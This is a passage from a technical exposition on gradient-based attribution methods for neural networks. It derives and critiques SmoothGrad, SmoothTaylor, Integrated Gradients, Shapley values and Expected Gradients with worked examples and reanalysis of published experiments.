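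Kinks cause less trouble for noise averaging than for path methods. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), the scores from Integrated Gradients depend on how the programmer wrote the function, but a noisy copy of the input lands exactly on the kink with probability zero. On average, half the copies have the gradient (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), so the expected result is (½, ½) however the function is written.

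### Slopes from outputs alone

The same integral can be differentiated in a second way. Substituting z = x + ε gives F_σ(x) = ∫ F(z) p(z − x) dz, in which x appears only inside the density. The derivative then acts on p instead of F, and for a Gaussian it multiplies the density by (z − x)/σ². The result is

E[∇F(x + ε)] = E[F(x + ε) ε] / σ².

Statisticians call this Stein's lemma. It turns an average gradient into an average of output times noise, so anyone can estimate a model's smoothed gradient from queries alone. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, write the score of feature i as the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by σ². A feature scores high if the output tends to rise when noise raises the feature. They also prove that these scores are the coefficients of a linear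 model fitted to the outputs at the noisy copies.

The right-hand side also works for the step function, where it correctly gives 0.8. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends it for functions that jump or whose gradients are unavailable. The textbook adds that the estimate is unbiased for the smoothed function but biased for the original one, so more samples bring it closer to the slope of F_σ, not F.

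Applying the lemma to gradients instead of outputs gives second derivatives. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so they can't measure how features interact, but the smoothed network has derivatives of every order. *SmoothHess* (2023) estimates the smoothed network's second derivatives from gradients at noisy copies of the input. For the running example g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂² + x₁x₂, this gives an interaction of 1 between the two features, from the term x₁x₂.

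### Seven points for a change of five

At a noisy copy of (1, 1), the gradient of g is (4 + ε₂, 3 + ε₁ + 2ε₂). The noise averages to zero, so SmoothGrad returns (4, 3). Stein's lemma gives the same answer from the outputs, which are

g(1 + ε₁, 1 + ε₂) = 5 + 4ε₁ + 3ε₂ + ε₂² + ε₁ε₂.

When we multiply by ε₁ and average, every term except 4ε₁² averages to zero because it contains an odd power of ε₁ or ε₂. The average of 4ε₁² is 4σ², and dividing by σ² gives 4. The same steps with ε₂ give 3.

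These scores equal the plain gradient's for any noise size. The smoothed model is g + σ², so smoothing only adds a constant, as it does for any quadratic. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed output rises from 0.25 at (0, 0) to 5.25 at (1, 1). The scores add up to 7, but the output changes by 5 in both the smoothed model and the original.

Multiplying by the input changes nothing here, as with the plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues warn that the multiplication can also mislead in images, because a sharp black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even if the underlying map has none.

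SmoothGrad satisfies implementation invariance, dummy and linearity because the plain gradient does and averaging preserves all three. Agarwal and colleagues prove linearity for the expected scores. With finitely many noisy copies of the input, linearity holds exactly only if every model receives the same noise.

Completeness fails, and without a baseline it is unclear what the scores should add up to. Choosing a baseline afterwards does not change the scores. They are (4, 3) whether the input is compared with (0, 0), from which the output rises by 5, or with (1, 0), from which it rises by 2. The scores are also rates, in units of output per unit of feature, so adding a score for age to a score for income has no clear meaning.

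These results assume that the average keeps the signs of the slopes. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, where the slopes can be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. Taking absolute values after averaging affects only the display, but taking them before averaging changes the method. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is then no longer the gradient of a smoothed model. For the rippled line h(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the slopes average 1, but their absolute values average about 6.4 because the ripples no longer cancel.

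### How much noise

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces. If σ is so small that every copy stays in the same piece as the input, all the copies have the same gradient and averaging does nothing. For h, Gaussian noise multiplies the ripple by exp(−(1000σ)²/2), so the smoothed slope is

1 + 10 exp(−(1000σ)²/2) cos(1000x).

With σ = 0.0001, the slope varies almost as much as it does without noise, but with σ = 0.003, roughly half a cycle of the ripple, it stays between 0.89 and 1.11. So the noise has to be comparable in size to the fluctuations it is meant to remove.

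Too much noise causes the opposite problem. For the saturating model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, raising σ from 0.5 to 5 increases the averaged slope from 0.023 to 0.42. But 0.42 is the slope of the smoothed model, which does not approximate the real model at x = 2. The smoothed model outputs −0.53 there, while the real model outputs 1.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that the distance between smoothed and unsmoothed maps grew steadily with σ for networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They also prove an upper bound on this distance proportional to σ, though no such bound can hold at the kinks of a ReLU network, where arbitrarily small noise can make the gradient jump. They call closeness to the original gradient "fidelity" and suggest that it matters most in debugging, when someone wants to know why a particular network made a mistake. Larger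 noise makes the maps of separately trained networks more alike, which is useful to someone more interested in what the images show than in the network.

Noise can also push a pixel beyond black or white. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 ImageNet photographs with σ at 20 per cent of the pixel range. About 12.6 per cent of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph was affected. Averaging more noisy copies does not remove this effect, because it is part of the smoothed model that SmoothGrad explains. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, scales each pixel's noise in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range. In a simulation, this cut the expected share of invalid values from 16 per cent to 1.4 per cent. But a fully white or fully black pixel gets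 no noise, so neighbouring pixels in an overexposed sky stay tied and the problem with kinks returns.

### What the higher derivatives do

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the average gradient in powers of σ. With one feature, their series is

E[F′(x + ε)] = F′(x) + (σ²/2) F⁽³⁾(x) + (σ⁴/8) F⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

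Odd powers of the noise average to zero, so every other derivative of F′ drops out. Since no term in the series looked like a smoothed gradient, they concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". This seems to contradict the result about convolution.

The series is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the higher-derivative terms do the smoothing. F⁽³⁾ is the second derivative of the slope F′. It is negative where the slope peaks and positive where it bottoms out, so the second term lowers the peaks and raises the troughs. For h with σ = 0.001, the series multiplies the ripple in the slope by 1 − 1/2 + 1/8 − 1/48 + … = exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607, which is the same factor the convolution formula gives.

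The series has a more serious limitation for ReLU networks. All derivatives of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) are zero at x = 2, so every term in the series is zero, yet SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 returns 0.023. That value comes entirely from the remainder, which the series omits. Seo and colleagues assume a function with many continuous derivatives and argue that networks can approximate such functions closely. But a smooth function that closely follows a kink has very large higher derivatives near it, so the remainder need not be small.

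They also analyse VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, and find that it does not depend on the gradient at the input. In the running example the variances are σ² and 5σ², or 0.25 and 1.25, and changing 3x₁ to 300x₁ would leave both unchanged. Sarpong and Commey describe both SmoothGrad and VarGrad as estimates of a smoothed model's gradient, but this cannot be right for VarGrad, since it gives x₁ a score of zero in the model 3x₁. VarGrad is also not linear in the model, because doubling the model quadruples the scores.

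### How many copies

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, separate two choices that SmoothGrad makes with a single Gaussian. The weighting of points around the input determines the value the average converges to, while the sampling distribution determines only how fast it converges. Averaging over more noisy copies of the input therefore reduces the random error but does not change the gap between F_σ and F.

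*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the general rule that the variance of an average of n independent samples shrinks like 1/n. The typical error therefore shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many gradients. For g with σ = 0.5 and 50 copies, the standard error is 0.07 for x₁ and 0.16 for x₂.

Using Stein's lemma to estimate the same scores from outputs is much noisier. The standard error for x₁ is about 1.75, and matching the gradient version would take about 610 times as many copies. Most of this error comes from multiplying the constant 5 in the output by random noise. Subtracting g(1, 1) = 5 from every output leaves the expected score unchanged and reduces the standard error to 0.92.

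Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the gradient is bounded, the number of copies needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In their experiments on bankruptcy and online-shopping data, about 100 copies were enough, far fewer than the theory required. But those networks were small, with at most 15 features.

### Less sampling

For a network with one hidden layer, sampling is unnecessary. Suppose F(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Noise in the input shifts the signal entering unit j by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ‖wⱼ‖, where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The unit's expected slope is the probability that this signal is positive, so

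E[∇F(x + ε)] = Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼ Φ((wⱼ·x + bⱼ) / (σ‖wⱼ‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z. Noise thus turns each unit's on-off switch into a gradual one. For the saturating example at x = 2, the formula gives Φ(−2), or 0.023, with a single evaluation. Wang and colleagues recall a similar finding by Dombrowski and colleagues, that replacing ReLU with softplus in such a network and taking the plain gradient gives a good approximation to SmoothGrad.

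In deeper networks, the signals entering the later layers are no longer Gaussian, so the formula does not hold. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee et al., 2025) proposes SmoothDiff, which splits the expected derivatives across the network and deals only with the non-linear parts, where the shattering arises. The paper reports that SmoothDiff is more than 100 times faster than sampling.

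Averaging gradients layer by layer is not exact in general, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are uncorrelated. For example, applying ReLU twice gives the same function as applying it once, so the smoothed slope at x = 0 is ½ in both cases. But if the two layers are averaged separately, each has a slope of ½ and their product is ¼. A method that multiplied the separate averages would therefore lose implementation invariance, which SmoothGrad has.

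*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also softens the on-off switches with a formula instead of repeated noisy evaluations. Its method, Semantic Pullbacks, is based on the same intuition as SmoothGrad but is not designed to reproduce the smoothed gradient. It can be combined with noise averaging.

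## SmoothTaylor: its derivation and what it computes

SmoothGrad's scores are slopes, so they don't add up to a change in output. SmoothTaylor uses the same noisy gradients but multiplies each one by the step from the noisy copy back to the input before averaging. Each product is in units of output, as in a path method. But the steps are equally likely to point in any direction, so any constant part of the slope cancels in the average, leaving a measure of how sharply the output bends along each feature.

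### Expanding around a root

The derivation starts from Taylor's theorem. If F is smooth and z is a point near the input x, then

F(x) ≈ F(z) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ(z).

Each term in the sum is the slope of F in one feature at z, multiplied by the change in that feature from z to x. Together the terms approximate F(x) − F(z), so they explain the output at x relative to the output at z. Goh and colleagues call z a root.

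The word "root" comes from an earlier paper by Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They used it literally, for a point z where F(z) = 0, so that the terms of the Taylor expansion approximate the whole of F(x). In their illustration, the input is a photograph of a building and the root is the same photograph with the building blurred out. They wanted the root to be as close to the input as possible, so that it removes the object and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

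The scores depend heavily on the choice of root. For the model x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), the root (0, 1) gives scores (1, 0) and the root (1, 0) gives (0, 1), even though the output is 1 at both roots.

The expansion is accurate only if the slopes barely change between z and x. For ReLU networks, *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) shows that the root must lie in the same linear region as the input, the connected set of points around the input that share its gradient. For example, the saturating model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 1 at x = 2. The expansion correctly gives 1 from the root 1.5, which is on the same flat stretch. From the root 0.5, where the output is 0.5 and the slope is 1, it gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

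Sixt and Landgraf add that the error cannot be bounded once the root leaves the region. No single bound holds for all networks, but for any one network the error is at most twice its steepest slope times the distance from root to input. This bound is not very useful, because it is twice the largest possible sum of the terms.

Linear regions can also be tiny, because in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the depth of the network. According to Sixt and Landgraf, shattered gradients were one of the stated reasons that deep Taylor decomposition expands a network layer by layer instead of all at once. SmoothTaylor goes back to expanding the whole network at once and uses averaging to deal with the erratic gradients.

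### Averaging over roots

Since no single root is clearly the right one, Goh and colleagues draw R roots z₁, …, z_R at random and average the results:

ST(x) = (1/R) Σᵣ (x − zᵣ) ⊙ ∇F(zᵣ),

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. They define the method itself as an integral over a set S of roots, which the sum approximates:

STᵢ(x) = ∫ (xᵢ − zᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ(z) dz, with z ranging over S.

As written, the integral has the wrong scale. It comes from a matching approximation of F(x), and for a model that always outputs 1, that approximation equals the volume of S instead of 1. The formulas work if dz stands for a probability distribution over the roots, as the sum also implies. SmoothTaylor is then the expected value of (xᵢ − zᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ(z).

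Goh and colleagues note two differences from Integrated Gradients. The step xᵢ − zᵢ changes from root to root and so has to stay inside the average, while IG multiplies once by the full distance from the baseline. And the roots need not lie on a path. (If they did lie on the straight line from baseline to input, the changing step would still give the most weight to gradients near the baseline.)

"Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution" argues that averaging over more roots improves the Taylor approximation. Averaging reduces the random variation from the choice of roots, but it can't remove an error that the expansions have in common. For the running example g at (1, 1), the expansion from the root (1 + ε₁, 1 + ε₂) falls short of g(1, 1) by ε₂² + ε₁ε₂. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the expected shortfall is σ², regardless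 of the number of roots.

### "Loosely" complete

The averaged approximation still contains the outputs at the roots, which are not part of any feature's score. Goh and colleagues remove them by choosing roots whose output is close to F(x), so that the two cancel. They say the remaining terms loosely satisfy completeness, "just like the *IG* method".

The comparison with IG is misleading. IG with baseline (0, 0) divides 5 points of g's output between the two features, whereas SmoothTaylor's scores must add up to roughly zero once F(x) and F(z) cancel. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would meet that requirement perfectly. Montavon and colleagues, by contrast, chose their roots to make the total as large as the output itself.

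Matching the outputs doesn't guarantee a total near zero either. The point (2, −1) is a perfect root for g by this criterion, because g equals 5 both there and at the input (1, 1). The gradient at (2, −1) is (2, 0) and the step to the input is (−1, 2), so the scores are (−2, 0), which add up to −2 rather than 0.

Goh and colleagues choose roots by adding Gaussian noise to the input, z = x + ε, without regard to the model's output at those points. They first consider points where the predicted class switches, but worry that these might be too far from the input. They choose σ small enough for the Taylor approximation to be acceptable and large enough for the roots to reach many linear regions, so that the erratic part of the gradients averages out.

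For ReLU networks these two aims conflict, because the expansion is guaranteed to be exact only inside the input's own region. If every root stayed in that region, every gradient would be the same, and the scores would average to zero because the steps do. More generally, subtracting the gradient at x from the gradient at every root leaves the expected scores unchanged, and then only roots with a different gradient contribute. SmoothTaylor's expected scores in a ReLU network therefore come entirely from roots where the expansion is not guaranteed to be exact.

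### The theorem

Goh and colleagues then state a theorem, that with Gaussian roots SmoothTaylor is a special case of SmoothGrad. They use the name SmoothGrad in a broad sense, for any procedure that applies an attribution method M to noisy copies of the input and averages the results:

(1/R) Σᵣ M(x + εᵣ).

The theorem sets M = ∇F(x + ε)·ε, where the dot has to mean multiplication feature by feature.

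The definition multiplies the gradient by x − z, which is −ε, but the theorem multiplies it by ε, so the two versions give scores with opposite signs. The paper's maps and both of its quality measures use absolute values, so the error doesn't affect its results, but it would mislead anyone who reads a positive score as evidence for the predicted class.

The other problem is that M must be given x as well as the noisy copy, whereas an attribution method normally takes only the point whose output it explains. For example, the noisy copy (1.5, 1) could be the input (1, 1) with noise (0.5, 0) or the input (2, 1) with noise (−0.5, 0). The gradient of g at the copy is (4, 3.5) either way, but the theorem requires M to return (2, 0) in the first case and (−2, 0) in the second.

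Allowing that would make the theorem true once its sign is corrected, but nearly trivial, because every average over Gaussian noise would count as a special case of SmoothGrad. This includes the Stein's lemma estimate, which is computed from outputs without gradients.

A more informative relation follows from writing the step as x − z and multiplying out:

SmoothTaylor = x ⊙ SmoothGrad − (average of gradient × input over the noisy copies).

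Both terms on the right use the same noisy gradients. The first multiplies them by the original input and the second by the noisy input. For g with σ = 0.5, the two terms are (4, 3) and (4, 3.5), so their difference is (0, −0.5).

### The expected score

Goh and colleagues do not work out what SmoothTaylor converges to as the number of roots grows, but it follows from applying Stein's lemma to the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ instead of the output:

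E[εᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x + ε)] = σ² ∂/∂xᵢ E[∂F/∂xᵢ(x + ε)].

The average on the right is the SmoothGrad score, ∂F_σ/∂xᵢ. Differentiating it and restoring the minus sign gives

E[STᵢ(x)] = −σ² ∂²F_σ/∂xᵢ².

SmoothTaylor's expected score is thus the second derivative of the smoothed model in that feature, multiplied by −σ².

This also holds for ReLU networks, because *SmoothHess* proves the required version of the lemma for any Lipschitz function. SmoothTaylor's expected scores are −σ² times the diagonal of the Hessian that SmoothHess estimates.

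In the running example, the noisy gradient is (4 + ε₂, 3 + ε₁ + 2ε₂) and the step back to the input is (−ε₁, −ε₂). Multiplying them feature by feature gives −4ε₁ − ε₁ε₂ for x₁, which averages to zero. For x₂, only the term −2ε₂² has a nonzero average, which is −2σ², or −0.5. The scores are therefore (0, −0.5).

Feature x₁ has the larger gradient, 4 against 3, and IG gives it 3.5 of the 5 points. But SmoothTaylor gives x₁ a score of zero, because g is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed. It also gives x₂ a negative score, even though raising x₂ raises the output.

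Comparing F(x) with the outputs at nearby points helps explain the minus sign. When σ is small, a feature's score is about twice the amount by which F(x) exceeds the average output when noise affects that feature alone. A positive score means that moving the feature slightly in either direction tends to lower the output. Since x₂² curves upwards, g(1, 1) is below the average of g at nearby values of x₂, so the score for x₂ is negative.

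For the saturating model f, the expected score depends on how close the input is to the bend rather than on the slope at the input. With σ = 0.5, the expected score is 0.027 both at x = 2, where the model is flat, and at x = 0, where the slope is 1. It rises to 0.2 at the bend, x = 1.

On a linear model, SmoothTaylor's expected score for every feature is zero, whatever the value of σ. Suppose an insurer charges 300 dollars plus 40 dollars for each past claim. Any explanation of a high premium should mention the claims. IG with a baseline of no claims attributes 40 dollars to each claim, but SmoothTaylor attributes nothing to them on average.

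SmoothTaylor's expected attributions for a linear model are zero for the same reason that it needs no baseline. Its roots are centred on x, so on average it compares the input with itself. Any other distribution of roots with mean x would also give zero, and centring the roots elsewhere would amount to choosing a baseline.

The average output at the roots is F_σ(x), so the scores should add up to F(x) − F_σ(x). For g, the total should be 5 − 5.25 = −0.25, but it is −0.5. The total is twice what it should be for every quadratic model. Reducing the noise doesn't fix this, because both numbers shrink together. Using another distribution of roots wouldn't make the scores complete for every model either.

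Second derivatives can still be useful. *SmoothHess* reports how well different approximations predict a network's output near an input. For class scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and points within a distance of 0.25, the approximation from SmoothGrad's slopes alone had a mean squared error of 0.013. Adding the smoothed second derivatives cut the error to about 0.001. But that approximation also uses the slopes, which SmoothTaylor's average discards.

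SmoothTaylor has one practical advantage here, which is that it gets the diagonal of the matrix, one number per feature, with about as much computation as SmoothGrad. The full matrix has on the order of 10¹⁰ entries for an ImageNet photograph, which *SmoothHess* acknowledges as a limitation. Dividing SmoothTaylor's scores by −σ² would give a good estimate of the smoothed output's curvature in each pixel.

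### How Integrated Gradients shares out the other terms

IG can be understood as a rule for dividing all the terms of a Taylor expansion among the features, including those beyond first order. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) work out this rule in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*. Up to second order, IG gives each feature its own first-order term, its own squared term and half of every product term it shares with another feature. For g, whose expansion around (0, 0) is g itself, this gives the usual IG attributions of (3.5, 1.5).

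Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that IG always divides higher-order products among their variables in proportion to their exponents, the rule that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find equitable.

SmoothTaylor's total is wrong because it keeps only the first-order terms at each root. For g, applying IG's rule at the same Gaussian roots adds ε₂² + ½ε₁ε₂ to x₂'s score at each root, which averages to 0.25. This changes x₂'s score from −0.5 to −0.25, while x₁'s score stays at zero. The new total of −0.25 equals g at the input minus its average at the roots.

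This corrected version is IG averaged over Gaussian baselines around the input, which the 2020 paper presents as a common choice. The paper favours these baselines because they counter IG's bias against pixels close to a fixed baseline. But they also cancel the slopes, so every feature of a linear model again gets a score of zero. Unlike SmoothTaylor's scores, IG's still have the right total for any model.

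The same paper provides some evidence that the extra terms matter. It compares how badly first-order and second-order explanations predicted the effect of changing images of handwritten digits. Including the second-order terms reduced the average error from 0.48 to 0.27 for a network with sigmoid units, and from 0.84 to 0.75 for one with softplus units.

### The noise left over

With finitely many roots, the steps don't cancel completely. On a linear model with weights wᵢ, SmoothTaylor returns −wᵢ times the average of the noise in feature i over the R roots. That average has standard deviation σ/√R, so the score's typical size is |wᵢ|σ/√R. With σ = 0.5 and 200 roots, this is about 3.5 per cent of the weight's size, and the sign is random.

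This leftover is proportional to the gradient, so a map of its absolute values shows the size of the gradient at each pixel multiplied by a random factor. A viewer would recognise it as a speckled gradient map. Normalising the map hides that all the scores shrink towards zero as R grows.

Whether the leftover or the expected score dominates depends on the noise. The leftover grows in proportion to σ, and the expected score roughly with σ². For g with 200 roots:

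| σ | Score of x₁, with standard error | Score of x₂, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 ± 0.14 | −0.5 ± 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0 ± 0.014 | −0.005 ± 0.011 |

x₂ clearly stands out at the larger σ. At the smaller σ, the leftover is much larger than the expected score, and x₁ has a slightly larger score than x₂ in absolute value on average, as it does in the plain gradient.

### The 2020 experiment

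Goh and colleagues tested SmoothTaylor on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images with two trained classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. They explained the class that the network predicted, whether or not it was correct. They used two measures, and lower is better for both.

The first measure checks whether the highlighted parts of an image matter to the network. It ranks windows of 15 × 15 pixels by average absolute score and replaces the top 30 with random values, one after another. At each step, it tries 50 random fillings and records the average class score as a share of the original. The result is the area under the curve of these shares over the 30 steps, which would be about 30 if the class score never fell.

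The second measure adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the normalised map of absolute scores, at several levels of magnification. Smooth maps do well on it whether or not they are correct, and a map that gave every pixel the same score would get 0, the best possible result.

| Method | DenseNet121: perturbation | DenseNet121: roughness | ResNet152: perturbation | ResNet152: roughness |
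|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 23.63 | 1.52 | 22.87 | 1.51 |
| IG, average of 20 noise baselines | 21.43 | 1.39 | 21.02 | 1.32 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 200 roots | 21.13 | 1.16 | 20.86 | 1.07 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ tuned for perturbation | 19.55 | 1.14 | 19.30 | 1.05 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ tuned for roughness | 22.14 | 0.99 | 22.52 | 0.85 |

SmoothTaylor with a fixed σ beat IG on both measures. On the perturbation measure, though, most of its gain over IG with a black baseline came from dropping that baseline. Replacing the black baseline with random noise lowered IG's score from 23.63 to 21.43 on DenseNet121. SmoothTaylor improved on IG with the noise baseline by only 0.30 on DenseNet121 and 0.16 on ResNet152. In their conference slides, Goh and colleagues describe averaged IG as only "a little worse".

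SmoothTaylor also needed fewer gradients per image than averaged IG: 200, compared with 1,000 for 20 baselines with 50 steps each. Its advantage in smoothness held for every fixed σ between 0.3 and 0.7 and was clearer than its advantage in perturbation.

The experiment's stated aim was to compare SmoothTaylor with IG, so the results include no scores for SmoothGrad or the plain gradient. SmoothGrad would have been the most relevant comparison, because the theorem presents SmoothTaylor as a kind of SmoothGrad. Goh and colleagues also concede that layer-wise relevance propagation produced maps that looked less noisy and more sensitive.

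### Tuning the noise for each image

The size of linear regions varies from one input to another, so Goh and colleagues propose choosing σ separately for each image, a method they call adaptive noising. The search starts from the average absolute pixel value and moves σ up or down in steps of 0.1 as long as the chosen measure improves. When neither direction improves it, the search shortens the step by 10%. After a few such failures or 20 moves, it stops and keeps the best σ found.

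This gave the lowest score in each column, including the 19.55 on DenseNet121. But the search minimised the measure reported in the table, on the same images, and IG got no such tuning. The roots and random fillings change between trials, so picking the best trial would lower the reported score somewhat even if σ made no difference. The size of the drop suggests that σ does matter, but 19.55 against 21.43 isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. Goh and colleagues nevertheless call the results conclusive evidence that adaptive noise is preferable to constant noise.

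Tuning also shows that the two measures conflict. The σ chosen for smoothness lowered the roughness on DenseNet121 to 0.99 but raised the perturbation score to 22.14, which is worse than the score for averaged IG. A smoother map can therefore be a poorer guide to what the network uses. Tuning for perturbation also takes a lot of computation, because each trial value of σ requires about 1,500 runs of the network.

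### Why the maps still score well

Leftover noise partly explains why SmoothTaylor does well at finding important pixels even though its expected score does not depend on the gradient. The perturbation measure averages absolute scores over windows of 225 pixels. If the slopes in a window are similar, averaging reduces the variation from the random factors to about 5 per cent, so the ranking of windows closely follows the average size of the gradient.

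The experiment includes a near-perfect test of this. Goh and colleagues say that with σ = 0.0001, most roots stay in the input's linear region. The map is then almost entirely gradient times leftover noise and should contain no useful information on average. It scored 23.45 on DenseNet121, slightly better than IG with a black baseline, and 23.00 on ResNet152, slightly worse.

Larger noise improves the leftover itself. In a photograph with about 150,000 values, the noise in one pixel has little effect on that pixel's own slope, so the size of the leftover follows the root mean square of the slope across all the roots. This root mean square is closely related to Squared SmoothGrad, which *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) lists as a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them. Squares can't cancel, so the root mean square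 is much steadier than the gradient at one point. It would explain good perturbation scores at σ = 0.5 even if the second derivatives contributed nothing.

The results for different numbers of roots support the same conclusion. On DenseNet121 with σ = 0.5, the score was 21.74 with 10 roots, and using 200 improved it by only 0.61, even though the leftover is about 4.5 times as large with 10 roots as with 200.

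Still, leftover noise probably doesn't make up the whole map. More roots shrink the noise, but normalisation undoes the shrinking, so a map made only of noise shouldn't get much smoother. On DenseNet121, roughness fell from 1.55 with 10 roots to 1.23 with 100 and 1.16 with 200, which suggests that a steadier component was emerging.

That could well be due to the curvature, because the effect of a pixel's slope averages out under symmetric noise, and the expected drop in the class score then depends mainly on the second derivative. SmoothTaylor's signed score is therefore a sensible predictor of how much noise lowers the class score. This matches the experiment only roughly, because the random fillings aren't centred on the original pixels and the absolute values treat a rise in the class score like a fall.

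Pairing each root x + ε with its mirror image x − ε would help distinguish the two explanations, because the leftover from a linear model would cancel exactly and the curvature would remain. If the perturbation score then got much worse, that would mean the original maps scored well mostly because of the leftover.

SmoothTaylor doesn't seem to be widely used. It is not among the fourteen methods that Deng and colleagues unified in 2023, or among the 105 works cited in the 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, though that survey covers SmoothGrad, VarGrad and several variants of IG. Neither list is exhaustive, so some people may well be using it.

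## Random routes, random baselines and random sample points

SmoothTaylor's definition allows any set of roots, not only points around the input. If the roots lie on the straight line from a baseline to the input, the method is closely related to Integrated Gradients (IG). Several methods in this area are easy to confuse because they all involve random draws. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) describes SmoothGrad as repeating an analysis with some randomness, and adds that for IG one can randomise the integration path. But randomising the path between fixed ends leaves the total of the scores unchanged, while SmoothGrad's noise moves the input and usually changes the total.

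### Random routes between fixed ends

If the route is random but always runs from the baseline x′ to the input x, the method averages over paths, and its scores still sum to F(x) − F(x′). The standard example is the Shapley value, in which features switch from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each feature's score is the average change in output when that feature switches.

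Some banks use single orders of this kind without gradients. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) considers a bank whose credit loss forecast changes between two runs, after the loan portfolio, the economic scenario and the models have all changed. Analysts often replace one input at a time and rerun the forecast each time. As with g, the split depends on the order, and averaging over all orders removes this dependence.

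With n features there are n! orders, but many of them share the same intermediate steps. Let x_S be the baseline with the features in the set S switched to their input values. The Shapley value is then

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [F(x_S∪{i}) − F(x_S)],

where S runs over all sets that leave out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. An exact calculation therefore needs at most 2ⁿ outputs. If the bank already has both forecasts, five inputs require 30 extra runs, but 20 inputs require more than a million.

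Sampling some of the orders takes less computation and doesn't affect the total, because each order is complete on its own. For the running example g, a single random order gives x₁ and x₂ either 3 and 2 or 4 and 1, so the errors cancel and the total is always 5. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even one order takes 10,000 evaluations for an image of 100 × 100 pixels, far more than IG needs. They also suspect that mixtures of input and baseline could distort the scores, because they may look like nothing in the training data.

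In the bank's case, some mixtures can't be run, because a new model may need data in a format that the old portfolio lacks. Mei and Lin suggest treating such inputs as a single input. IG often doesn't help here, because no point lies halfway between two versions of a program.

The orders need not be equally likely. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) defines a "random order value" for any probability distribution over orders. The Owen value, for example, uses only orders that keep the members of a group together. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives each feature ⅓, because each is equally likely to switch last. If x₁ and x₂ form a group, x₃ switches last half the time, and the scores are (¼, ¼, ½). Grouping also reduces the number of outputs needed. By Mei and Lin's bound, 20 inputs in five groups of four need at most 1,152 instead of 1,048,576. But the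 Owen value is a different attribution, not a faster way to calculate the Shapley value, so the choice of groups needs its own justification.

Robert Weber proved a theorem for random orders that closely resembles the one for monotone paths. As *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states it, a method is a random order value if and only if it satisfies efficiency, linearity, null player and monotonicity. The first three correspond to completeness, linearity and dummy, and monotonicity takes the place of NDP. But Weber's theorem concerns only the outputs at the corners of the box between baseline and input, where every feature has either its baseline value or its input value. IG also depends on how the model behaves inside the box.

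Shuffling smaller steps connects the two. Murphy and Shrestha split the revealing of each feature into k steps and average over the possible orders of all the steps. We can do the same with input values, moving each feature in k equal steps. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the score of x₂ is then

⅓ + 1/(6k).

This is ½, the Shapley value, when k = 1, and 0.35 when k = 10. As k grows, it approaches IG's score of ⅓ because the shuffled staircases get closer to the straight line. The total is 1 for every k.

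### Random baselines

Expected Gradients randomises the start of the path. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wanted to avoid an arbitrary baseline such as a black image. They draw a baseline X′ from the training data, compute IG from X′ to the input, and average over baselines:

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, X′, F)].

The IG scores for any one baseline X′ sum to F(x) − F(X′), so their average over random baselines sums to F(x) − E[F(X′)]. In the insurance case, the averaged scores sum to the difference between a customer's premium and the average premium. Sarpong and Commey list Expected Gradients as complete, which is right only if completeness is defined using this average output instead of the output at a single baseline.

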